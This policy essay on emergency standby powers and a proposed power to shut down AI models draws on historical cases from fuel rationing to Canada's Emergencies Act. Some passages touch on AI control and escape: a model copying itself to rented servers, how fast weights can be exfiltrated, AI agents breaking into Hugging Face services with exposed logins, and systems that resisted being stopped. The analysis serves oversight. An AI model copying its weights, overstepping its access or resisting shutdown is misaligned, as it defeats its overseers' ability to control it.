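| California's order | — | Studies and data collection |

None of these leaves the decision to an official, so none is strictly a standby power. But the first three could work without anyone passing another law during a crisis.

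### What the figures would miss

Suppose a state has ten million workers and 4.3% unemployment, and 200,000 of them answer customer inquiries. AI displaces a quarter of these 200,000, and none finds another job. That is a severe loss for the occupation, but it raises the state's unemployment rate only to 4.8%, below the thresholds for Extended Benefits and in the Senate bill. If half of the displaced workers take lower-paid jobs, the rate rises only to about 4.55%.

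New entrants are even harder to see in the unemployment data. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so she is not counted in the insured rate and would get nothing if Extended Benefits began. The total rate includes her while she looks for work, but not if she gives up or goes back to college. This group may well be the first AI affects. Anthropic cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. It proposes paying entrants who can document a long search once unemployment reaches 10%, but a young person could need help long before then.

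How fast unemployment rises also matters. The next table compares a sudden shock, in which unemployment rises from 4.3% by 0.5 percentage points a month, with a slow shift, in which it rises by 0.04 points a month. In both scenarios, every state is assumed to follow the same path, and the calculations use three-month averages.

| Trigger | Sudden shock | Slow shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Month 2 | Never |
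| Senate bill (5.5%) | Month 4 | Month 31 |
| Extended Benefits, total rate (6.5%) | Month 6 | Month 56 |
| Anthropic's second tier (10%) | Month 13 | Month 144 |

The Sahm rule is the quickest to respond in a crash but useless in the slow case, where unemployment rises by 2.4 points over five years but never by half a point within a year. A sensible law would combine a test of how fast unemployment has risen with a test of how high it is.

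Figures for single occupations would show concentrated damage sooner, but they have other problems. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorted 921 occupations and put about 18% of jobs at relatively high risk of automation. Since early 2024, however, unemployment has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in the most exposed ones. OpenAI notes that this does not rule out an effect, since the damage may appear first in hiring or wages. False alarms would also be common. If all 921 occupations were healthy, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 46 of them each time.

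Employers who are asked directly why they cut jobs may have reasons to misreport. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI because that sounds better to investors, while a company that has automated the work may deny it if the admission brings a tax or a longer notice period. California's order relies on voluntary feedback from businesses. SB 951, a Californian bill, would go further and require 90 days' notice of AI-driven layoffs that affect at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, according to the law firm Reed Smith's description of the May 2026 version. Even an honest employer might struggle to tell which layoffs are AI-driven. If a firm buys an AI system in March, loses a client in June and dismisses thirty people in July, both events may have contributed. A requirement to give notice of layoffs would also not cover a firm that stops hiring graduates but dismisses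 no one.

A legislature can avoid most of this by paying workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that aid only for industry-specific displacement would repeat the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The institute wants to expand programs that cover every unemployed worker. The Progressive Policy Institute is designing "livelihood insurance" triggered by broad changes in an occupation. The project is one of 14 funded in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), with results due in 2027. The insurer would have to measure whether the occupation had declined, but not whether AI was responsible. The cause would matter only if Congress wanted AI companies to fund the aid, and even then it could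 tax their revenue without attributing any layoffs to them.

False alarms also cost much less here than in a model shutdown. Thirteen extra weeks at the average benefit come to about $6,200 a person, so mistakenly extending support to 10,000 people in a healthy occupation would cost at most $62 million, and most of the recipients would still have been out of work. This is a good reason to let income support start automatically on fairly weak evidence. New entrants would need a separate payment that does not depend on past earnings, because the program excludes them however well the trigger works.

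## Whether a standby power works when it is called on

A standby power can fail because nobody is able to carry it out once an official activates it, much as many states took months to pay the pandemic's extended unemployment benefits. It can also fail because no official activates it, even though it would work. Staff, money and practice make a power easier to carry out, but they do little to make officials willing to use it.

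### A rationing plan without a rationing system

In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress gave the President until June 1976 to submit standby plans for rationing motor fuel. Almost two years after the deadline, Congress's audit office complained that none had arrived (GAO 1978). Congress rejected a plan in May 1979, during the shortage that followed the Iranian revolution, and did not reject a new one in July 1980.

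Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980), the President could start rationing only after finding that fuel supplies were, or soon would be, 20% short of normal demand for at least 30 days. The government also had to be unable to manage the shortage with its other powers. Iran had supplied only 4–5% of American oil, so losing all of it would not have met the threshold. The President could ask Congress to waive the finding. Otherwise, the government's only tool for smaller shortages was its allocation program, which made suppliers sell to their customers from an earlier period. GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980) called that program "chaotic".

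A bigger shortage would not have brought rationing quickly either. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (1980) gave these estimates:

| Stage | Time | Cost (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the system | At least 12 months | $103 million |
| Keeping it ready | Indefinite | $25–39 million a year |
| Activating it | 90 days | $464 million |
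| Running it | As long as needed | $474 million a quarter |

If a President had ordered rationing before the preparation began, drivers would have waited about 15 months for their coupons, whereas the 1973 embargo lasted five months. The department also expected that in the first three months up to 10 million motorists might receive rations they were not entitled to, and up to 15 million people might not get rations they were owed.

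The government had already printed 4.8 billion coupons in the 1970s, for more than $10 million. According to Reason's *Viewpoint*, a hostile column by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, they decayed in an Army depot in Colorado. Their portrait of George Washington was so similar to the dollar bill's that change machines would have accepted them. The 1980 plan budgeted for 5 billion new coupons.

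The Reagan administration stopped funding the preparations in 1981 and did not ask Congress to renew the authority. GAO (1982) concluded that, apart from faster filling of the national oil reserve, the country was no better prepared for a major oil disruption than in 1973.

Abandoning rationing may well have been sensible. The department thought rationing justified only in a severe shortage with no better alternative, and if prices were free to rise, there might be no shortage. But a government that doubts a measure will probably not pay to keep it ready, so it is best to settle any doubts before the measure becomes law.

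### A draft register without a draft

The President cannot order a military draft without Congress, which let the authority to draft men lapse in 1973. The Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, could supply recruits only "if authorized by the President and Congress". It still keeps a register of men aged 18 to 25, at a cost of about $30 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2026).

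The Pentagon's target was to receive the first draftees within 193 days of mobilization and 100,000 within 210 days. In 2012 GAO reported that Selective Service System officials did not think they had the resources to meet it without making the draft less fair. The Pentagon had not reviewed the target since 1994. The register is also unreliable, because men have to sign up and report every change of address, and many do neither. Bernard Rostker, who ran the agency when registration resumed in 1980, told a national commission in 2019 that the system was "less than useless".

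In December 2025 Congress ordered the Selective Service System to register men automatically, using existing government records. Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026) reported that the agency sent a proposed rule to the White House on 30 March 2026. Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026) says the agency withdrew it on 23 July, after almost four months without a decision. The campaign leaflet *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026) says that in late November the agency had still published no details of the new system, which was due to start in December 2026. The agency's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) nevertheless describes 2025 as a year of "strengthened mission readiness".

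An AI regulator would depend on similar lists, such as who can shut down each model at any hour and which hospitals use it. If companies update these lists only when they remember to, the regulator will discover the errors during an emergency. It could find them earlier by calling a random selection of the listed contacts every month.

### Why closing the banks took less than two days

Franklin Roosevelt took office on Saturday, 4 March 1933, during a run on the banks that had already led most states to close or restrict them. Early on Monday he issued a proclamation closing every bank in the country. Officials in Herbert Hoover's outgoing administration had helped to draft it, and they chose the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 as its legal basis. That wartime law let the President regulate dealings in gold and currency.

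Hoover could have used the same statute, but his lawyers doubted that it applied in peacetime, and he would not act without Roosevelt's public support, which Roosevelt refused to give. Congress settled the doubt on 9 March by approving the proclamation retroactively and extending the 1917 Act to peacetime emergencies.

A draft and an old statute were enough to close the banks in 1933 because closing a bank requires no new administrative system. Rationing, by contrast, required the government to create what the U.S. Department of Energy called "an entirely new currency, complete with checking accounts". Reopening the banks was harder than closing them because officials had to decide which ones were sound. The first banks reopened on 13 March.

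Suspending a model that runs on its developer's own servers is much more like closing a bank. Anthropic suspended one within five hours in June 2026. Keeping customers' services going and judging when the model is safe to restart are harder.

The US government still drafts emergency orders in advance. Its Presidential Emergency Action Documents are proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that need little more than a signature. Officials began writing them in the 1950s for use after a nuclear attack, and the government has never published one. Related records show that early versions would have allowed the government to detain people it considered dangerous and to censor the news. Under George W. Bush, officials worked on at least one document that relied on section 706 of the Communications Act, the 1934 power over radio and wire facilities.

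An AI regulator should copy the advance drafting but not the secrecy. If it published a draft order for suspending a model, developers could point out instructions they could not follow. If the Commerce Department had done this before June, Anthropic could have warned that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Lawyers could also have raised objections before a crisis was under way. The regulator could put staff names and technical details useful to an attacker in a confidential annex.

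### Why Britain used other laws in the pandemic

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations on almost any subject. In March 2020 ministers chose not to use it. Instead, they took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament and imposed the lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

The government gave legal reasons for not using the 2004 Act. That Act can be used only if existing law might be too slow or not effective enough, and the 1984 Act already let the Health Secretary restrict people's movements to control an infection. The Court of Appeal later agreed that the 1984 Act covered the lockdown. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, also told MPs that, according to the government's legal advice, ministers had known about the problem for too long for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. A court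 might therefore have struck down regulations made under that Act.

But the 2004 Act would have given Parliament much more control. Both Houses could have amended the regulations, and would have had to approve them within seven days of receiving them, even if that meant returning from a recess. The regulations would have lapsed after 30 days. Under the route ministers chose, the Health Secretary signed the lockdown regulations on 26 March, the day after Parliament rose for Easter, and the Commons first debated them on 4 May. Outsiders cannot tell how much the difference in parliamentary control mattered to ministers, because the legal advice and political convenience favored the same choice.

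### Two decades unused, then eight days

The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. The directive lets the Council of member states give a whole group of displaced people the right to live and work in the EU without first examining each person's asylum claim. The Council can use this power when there is a "mass influx", for which the directive sets no numerical threshold. The Commission must make a proposal, and the Council then decides by qualified majority. Since 2014, that has meant at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

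Italy and Malta asked for the directive to be activated in 2011, when people were fleeing unrest in North Africa. More than a million people reached Europe in 2015, many of them from Syria, but the Council still did not activate it. Some governments feared that activation would attract more people or oblige them to accept a share of those who had arrived elsewhere. The trigger was vague, which made it easy to argue that it had not been met. In September 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the directive, which it considered outdated.

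Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March the Commission proposed activating the directive, and on 4 March the Council agreed unanimously, with effect from the same day. More than 650,000 people had crossed into the EU by 1 March, so nobody could seriously dispute that this was a mass influx. Most Ukrainians could already enter without a visa and travel for 90 days, so refusing to activate the directive would have left the same people in the EU with fewer rights. Governments also agreed not to send people back to the member state they had first reached, and each state could choose how to protect some non-citizen residents of Ukraine. These compromises probably did more to secure the vote than the majority rule, which had been available all along.

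By 2023 about four million people had this protection. National offices still had to register them, find them housing and enroll their children in school. But the central measure spared asylum offices millions of individual decisions, so it was fairly easy to start, as the bank holiday had been.

| | Civil Contingencies Act | Public Health Act, urgent procedure | Temporary Protection Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
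| Threshold | Threat of serious damage, urgent need, and existing law that may not be enough | For lockdown measures, a serious and imminent threat to public health | A "mass influx", with no number |
| Who decides | Ministers through an Order in Council, or a senior minister alone if that is too slow | A minister | The Council by qualified majority, after a Commission proposal |
| Approval by parliament | Both Houses within 7 days, with power to amend | Both Houses within 28 days, excluding long recesses | None; the European Parliament receives a report |
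| Time limit | 30 days, after which ministers may make new regulations | Set in the regulations | One year, extendable to three under the directive's terms |

### Giving an AI minister fewer reasons to wait

A minister with a power to suspend AI models could run into each of these obstacles. If the statute applied only when no other law was adequate, officials would have to try the other law first, which in the United States could mean issuing another export-control letter. The hypothetical Model Suspension Act avoids this by requiring the minister to rule out milder measures rather than other statutes.

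The trigger also should not require that the emergency be unforeseen. Experts have warned for years that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Under such a requirement, a developer's lawyers could repeat Rees-Mogg's argument, and each published warning would strengthen it. The statute should state that earlier warnings do not prevent activation.

The Commission did not propose activating the EU directive in 2015, so the Council never had to vote on it, and a lower voting threshold would not have been enough to activate it. An AI statute could prevent such a silence by adding a deadline to the minister's duty to explain inaction, such as 48 hours after the minister receives the testing institute's certificate.

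British ministers may also have preferred the public health law because it gave Parliament less control. As with American export-control law, the remedy is to stop governments from using the law with looser controls, rather than to weaken the safeguards in the purpose-built one.

### What was missing when AI systems kept running

In roughly 80% of the AI incidents that Perez studied, nobody stopped the system. The same data are the best available evidence on whether people were unable to stop it or could have but didn't. Perez drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a set of questions, then had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately apply them to the other 1,400. Rules Perez set in advance settled most disagreements, and Perez personally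 decided the contested cases involving agents or physical harm.

AI was incidental to 187 of the 1,400 incidents. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. (Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.) In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies halted it in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Built-in technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

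In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing. Usually this was legal or institutional authority, though the pattern reverses for systems that act on their own over several steps:

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an output or reacts to a single condition | 467 | 71 |
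| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts on its own over several steps | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

By these figures, new legal authority would have provided what was missing in at most 52% of the cases where no one stopped the system. In the other 48%, people either had a way to stop it and did not use it, or lacked the technology to do so.

The figure for missing authority may be too high. Under the coding rules, a deepfake spreading on a platform counted as a legal gap, even though reliable screening for such material does not exist either. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only about 60% of cases. Stops that prevented all harm are also less likely to appear in a database of reported incidents, so the true share of dangerous systems that are stopped is probably higher than 20%.

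The last row of the table is weak evidence about frontier models. Of the 30 autonomous systems without a technical means of stopping them, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents. A car that fails to recognize a truck needs better sensors, whereas a developer can usually switch off a model on its own servers. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. The database snapshot also predates the July break-in at Hugging Face.

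### What a government would have to be able to do

In an AI emergency, a government needs more than authority and an off switch. Mengesha and colleagues use the case of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers to show that planners should ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom it would have to consult and which legal powers it would need. To get varied scenarios for their pilot study, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and looked for cases that fit each combination.

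The paper rated 13 capabilities and found that most would not be available in time unless the government had prepared them. Existing institutions could partly handle cyberattacks and engineered pathogens but were much less able to handle a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute.

If a response needs twelve things to work and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all twelve work is only 54%. At 99% each, it rises to 89%. Drills that find the weakest part are therefore more useful than further improvements to the strongest. The number twelve is rough, because members of the research team rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two raters for each.

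China has gone further than most countries in writing a general plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI services, which followed in September, divide incidents into ten categories and four severity levels and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A Chinese provider can therefore look up what the authorities expect of it at each stage.

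However, the guidelines are advisory, and China's existing safety rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards at set capability thresholds. The American bills, by contrast, would let officials order a shutdown but include little on how the government would organize its response. A country needs both the power to order a shutdown and a plan for responding. Neither country has yet faced an AI catastrophe that would test its arrangements.

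### Drills and staff

A drill can create false confidence if it leaves out the difficult parts. In 1978 the Department of Energy simulated its standby program for sharing crude oil among refiners and judged it workable, but the exercise did not test the pricing rules, the filing deadlines or any real exchange of oil. When the department used its standby rules for gasoline the following year, its regular staff could not handle the sudden workload.

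An annual shutdown drill for a frontier model should begin when someone in the minister's office signs a practice order and end when the last affected server stops responding. The developer could move a small share of real traffic to a backup and then shut down the servers that had handled it. It should also practice stopping a single function, revoking agents' passwords and access keys, and restarting the model. Some drills should come without warning, at night or on a holiday.

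No step in stopping a model should depend on that model. If AI agents maintain the company's servers, the company needs a separate control path that the agents cannot change, and at least a few engineers who can use it without AI assistance.

The government also needs people on duty. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Four posts, for a model tester, a security engineer, a lawyer and someone to contact cloud companies, would take about 17 people, or closer to 20 allowing for holidays and illness. Their salaries would be a small expense for a national government, but AI companies also want to hire these specialists. The reserve corps that Winter and Bullock propose could help in a long emergency if its members already have security clearances.

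Each additional approval also takes time. Under a 1979 American law on saving fuel, states had up to 45 days to submit emergency plans, the federal government had 30 days to review them, and each state then got at least 90 days to try its plan. The federal backup plan could not have taken over for about 165 days. An afternoon's drill that included the consultations would have revealed this delay.

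### Keeping essential services running

An official will hesitate to switch off a model if hospitals and electric utilities cannot work without it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organizations to plan for losing their AI services, since a shutdown could interrupt everyday work around the world. Such plans would make the standby power easier to use and a shutdown less harmful.

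Switching to a competitor's model may not be enough. Suppose two companies each serve half the market and each uses 80% of its computing capacity. If one shuts down, the other has room for only a quarter of the displaced work, and somebody must decide whose work goes first. The gasoline rationing plan had a priority list that included ambulances, firefighters and public transport, but also newspaper delivery and car rental. A regulator should agree on a much shorter list before the emergency and test whether the services on it can switch.

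The two models may also share the fault that caused the shutdown, so the most important services need a way to work without any AI. A hospital could keep paper forms and have staff practice using them. A company whose product consists entirely of AI output may have no fallback, and compensation might be more useful to it than a plan.

The government should also check its own dependence on the models it might shut down. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Mythos 5 in June, the organizations using it to find and repair software flaws also lost access. In an emergency caused by cyberattacks, officials might need the same model to defend other systems, so a shutdown order should be able to exempt a few isolated copies.

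### Copies and computers out of reach

A shutdown order works best when the developer controls every server that holds a copy of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, and someone could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A developer could meet the invented Act's six-hour limit for taking a model offline and still leave time for 27 copies, made one after another.

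The reporting deadlines are slower still. California's SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. Officials cannot sign an order in time, so they need a permanent safeguard. If the servers that hold the weights could send out only 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take about nine days. Someone using many connections at once would need less time, but even one extra day might let engineers notice the copying.

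Once other people have downloaded the weights, a court can order those it can identify to delete them, but it is difficult to check that they have. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained orders requiring the photo company Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models. Perez notes that both orders depended on the companies' own sworn statements. A dishonest company could keep a copy or use it to train a slightly different model.

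Governments have sometimes disabled software on computers they did not control. In 2011 an American court let investigators replace the servers that commanded Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and order the malicious program to stop. This worked because the infected computers took instructions from those servers. A downloaded model can run without such a connection, although a group of agents that coordinates through a shared message board might be vulnerable in a similar way.

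National borders limit all of these methods. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. An American order could probably reach an American cloud company's data center in Ireland, because the court has power over the company's managers, but it would not bind a foreign company with no business in the United States. To reach that company's computers, a government would need help from the country where they are located. Agreeing in advance on whom to call and what evidence to send would be much easier than negotiating while the model was running.

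## Misuse and the safeguards against it

The legislators who create a standby power do not choose the official who eventually uses it, and that official may not share their aims. A power created to stop an engineered pathogen could, three elections later, belong to a minister who wants to silence a company. If each new government had a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the power, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would be.

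Healy, in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, cites a count of more than 130 standby powers that an American president can use after declaring a national emergency, most of which need little more than a signature. In the abstract of a forthcoming chapter, the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many of them "near-blank checks" (Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Justice Gorsuch made a similar complaint in a speech, deploring a situation where "everything is an emergency" (Somin, *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, 2026).

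### Jackson's loaded weapon

The best-known warning about such powers comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 1942 the army ordered people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast, and the government held about 120,000 people in camps. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, was convicted for staying, and the Court upheld his conviction 6–3. Jackson wrote that the principle of racial discrimination the majority had approved now "lies about like a loaded weapon", available to any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need.

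Jackson was warning about judicial precedents. He thought a military order would seldom outlast its emergency, but a court's approval of the order would remain in the law. A standby statute also remains in the law, so his warning applies to it, although a legislature can at least repeal it.

In his Korematsu dissent, Justice Robert Jackson also described how such a power grows. In 1943 the Court had upheld a night curfew on Japanese Americans and said it was deciding nothing else. A year later the majority relied on that ruling to approve removing them from their homes. Powers over AI could grow in the same way. If courts approved a two-week delay in publishing a model's weights, a later government could cite the ruling to defend an indefinite ban.

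Jackson had little faith in courts as the remedy. The only evidence of military necessity was General John DeWitt's unsworn statement, which nobody had cross-examined. Jackson thought judges would always be in this position, because the army could not safely disclose what it knew. He thought the chief restraint on commanders was the political judgment of their contemporaries. Barrett (2005), in *Justice Jackson's Korematsu Dissent*, praises his candor about how little judges can do to limit executive power in wartime. In 1983, when Korematsu was 64, a federal judge vacated his conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court.

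A judge reviewing an AI shutdown based on classified test results would face much the same difficulty.

### A power that Congress gave a reluctant president

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the President issue whatever orders he "may deem appropriate" to stabilize prices, rents, wages and salaries. The Act is part of *Public Law 91-379* (1970), where a margin note calls the power "standby controls". He did not have to find that inflation had reached a particular level or that milder steps had failed. Anyone who willfully disobeyed an order faced a fine of up to $5,000.

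The same statute created a board to write accounting standards for defense contractors. Congress supervised the board far more closely than the power to freeze the nation's wages, over which it kept no veto. The board had to publish its proposals, allow at least 30 days for comments, and then wait through 60 days of continuous session in which the two Houses could reject them.

The official purpose was to control the cost of living, but according to Financial History (2021), the Democratic majority also wanted to embarrass Richard Nixon, a Republican who believed in free markets. In the U.S. Senate debate, one speaker complained that the power would last only six months and expire just after the 1970 elections, and compared this to letting a fireman use water for only 30 minutes at a three-alarm fire.

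Nixon (1970), in his *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, said he had not intended to use the power and was signing the bill only because it also renewed an essential defense law. If Congress wanted controls, he wrote, it should "face up to its responsibilities" and make them mandatory. The House had just rejected a mandatory freeze by 270 votes to 11.

One year later Nixon froze wages, prices and rents for 90 days (Murphy 1986, *Economic Stabilization Act*). He could do so only because Congress had extended the power past its original expiry date of 28 February 1971. The Justice Department sued to stop some pay and price increases, and most of those cases ended in compromise. Consumer prices rose by only about 3% in 1972, the year Nixon won re-election, but by 11% in 1974. Oil and food shocks explain much of the later rise, but the controls had not ended inflation,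 and a second freeze in 1973 contributed to beef shortages.

In September 1971 a meat cutters' union argued in court that Congress could not delegate such a power and that the President could not cancel rights under an existing contract, as Financial History describes. A panel of three federal judges upheld the Act the next month. They reasoned in part that the executive would have to follow whatever standards it developed after the freeze, a limit that Congress had left out. Congress let the power expire in 1974.

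This case is evidence against relying on the character of the person in office. Congress knew who would hold the power, and he had said he did not intend to use it. The House had refused by a wide margin to order a freeze itself, yet Congress let him order one alone. Legislators should not give an AI minister the power to suspend models unless they would vote for the suspension themselves in the circumstances the law describes.

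### A quarantine law at the border

Title 42 is the section of American law on public health. In 1944 Congress used it to let the Surgeon General bar people and goods from countries where a contagious disease posed a serious danger to the United States. The idea dates to an 1893 law, passed amid fear that ships would bring cholera. The power later moved to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

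In March 2020, the CDC under President Trump invoked a public health law that Franklin Roosevelt had signed in 1944, and let border agents expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims. Agents carried out about 2.8 million expulsions in just over three years, most of them under President Biden, who inherited the policy. Because expulsion carried no legal penalty, many people tried again and were expelled more than once. The share of those caught who had already crossed within the year rose from 7% in 2019 to 27% in 2021.

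The order had a plausible health rationale in its first weeks, when there was no vaccine and border facilities were crowded. But it exempted American citizens, and trucks kept crossing. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second-ranking official, later told a House inquiry that most of the evidence at the time had not supported the policy. The law required a health official to make the decision, but this safeguard failed because the official worked for the President.

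Courts were a poor check too. In March 2022 an appeals court ruled that the government could not expel families to places where they would face persecution or torture, but it left the rest of the policy in force. When the CDC tried to end the order that spring, a judge in Louisiana blocked the attempt because the agency had not first invited public comment. Another judge struck the order down in November, but the Supreme Court kept it in force by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch dissented, objecting that courts should not prolong measures designed for one emergency because politicians had failed to deal with another. The expulsions stopped only in May 2023, when the government's pandemic emergency ended.

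The CDC introduced the policy overnight without public comment. An AI statute should make lifting an order at least as easy as issuing it.

### Nine days in Canada

Canada passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to keep emergency powers while preventing their abuse. It replaced the War Measures Act, under which the government had interned Japanese Canadians in the 1940s and arrested hundreds of people in Quebec without charge in 1970. The cabinet may declare a "public order emergency" only over a threat to Canada's security that no other law can deal with effectively.

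Justin Trudeau's government was the first to use Canada's Emergencies Act, on 14 February 2022. Truck drivers and other protesters against pandemic rules had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks and blocked several border crossings. The government banned some gatherings, compelled towing companies to help the police and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly 8 million Canadian dollars. The police cleared the protesters from central Ottawa the following weekend.

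The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Two days later, with the Senate still debating, the government revoked it. The Act may partly explain the quick revocation, because ministers had to defend the emergency in Parliament every day it lasted. But the streets were already clear, so ministers also had little to gain from keeping the emergency in force.

The Act required an inquiry to begin within 60 days of the revocation and to report within 360. Justice Paul Rouleau questioned Trudeau and other ministers in public. In February 2023 he reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold, but accepted that reasonable people could disagree. He also criticized the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen. In January 2024 the Federal Court disagreed with his conclusion, ruling that the declaration had been unreasonable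 and that some of the measures had violated constitutional rights. An appeals court upheld that ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the nine-day emergency.

Canada's intelligence service had assessed that the protests were not a security threat as its own statute defines the term, and the Emergencies Act uses the same definition. The service's director still advised Trudeau to invoke the Act. If the Act had required a written certificate from the service, as the hypothetical Model Suspension Act requires from its testing institute, the government probably could not have declared the emergency. Whether this is a reason for or against requiring certificates depends on whether the service or the government was right about the protests.

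### The case against an AI shutdown power

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes on AI, argues that growing concern about AI catastrophes could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He is worried about officials who are sincerely frightened. Public opinion makes early use of these powers more likely, because an official who moved too soon against an AI company might face no political consequences. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

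Klaassen and Frazier add that it remains "dangerously unclear" who may use a kill switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified. This is a fair criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, whose triggers could cover trivial incidents. The demand to wait for an actual emergency is harder to accept, because an order achieves very little once a developer has published dangerous weights. A legislature could address much of the concern by requiring strong evidence of a specific danger, even if no harm has happened yet.

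An official acting in bad faith could use the power to punish. Suppose five models fail the same safety test and the minister suspends only the one whose maker has criticized the government. The minister could truthfully say that the model was dangerous. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic makes this example plausible. A statute could require the minister to treat models with the same test result alike or explain the difference to a judge.

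Officials may be able to get a model delayed just by threatening an order. OpenAI delayed a model in June 2026 at the government's request, and there was no order for a court to examine. If Congress adds safeguards to formal orders, officials have more reason to ask informally instead. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an official may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, but a company has to prove the coercion, and it may not want to sue its regulator. Congress could require officials to log every request to delay or withdraw a model and send the log to an inspector within a day.

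A government could also use the power to take control of AI for itself. Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for the United States to ban private work on transformative AI on national security grounds and build it in a state project instead, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. But a government that could shut down every private model while running its own would have an enormous advantage over its domestic opponents. Exempting a few copies for cyber defense during a shutdown is sensible, but even that carries some of this risk. The statute should therefore limit exempt copies to named defensive tasks, give independent auditors the usage records, and forbid the government from taking possession of a suspended model's weights.

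Other critics fear that the mechanism itself is dangerous. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, expects it to seriously harm competition and security. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) warns of new risks to infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993. Government agencies would have held copies of the chip's keys, but in 1994 a researcher found a way to bypass the part that gave the agencies access.

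Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would receive the shutdown order and carry it out, so the government would have no remote control. Developers can already switch off models on their own servers. But a well-documented shutdown procedure that works within minutes would attract attackers, so a company should require two employees to approve its use.

### What supporters answer

Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says the power is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. A person who did the same would have committed a felony. The break-in is a good reason to have a way to stop such agents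 quickly, but it does not resolve the objection that the power could be misused.

Rejecting a new standby power because it could be misused leaves the older powers in place. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by writing a new power with better safeguards, but only if it also limits the older ones. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government is likely to regulate more harshly and less competently once it becomes alarmed.

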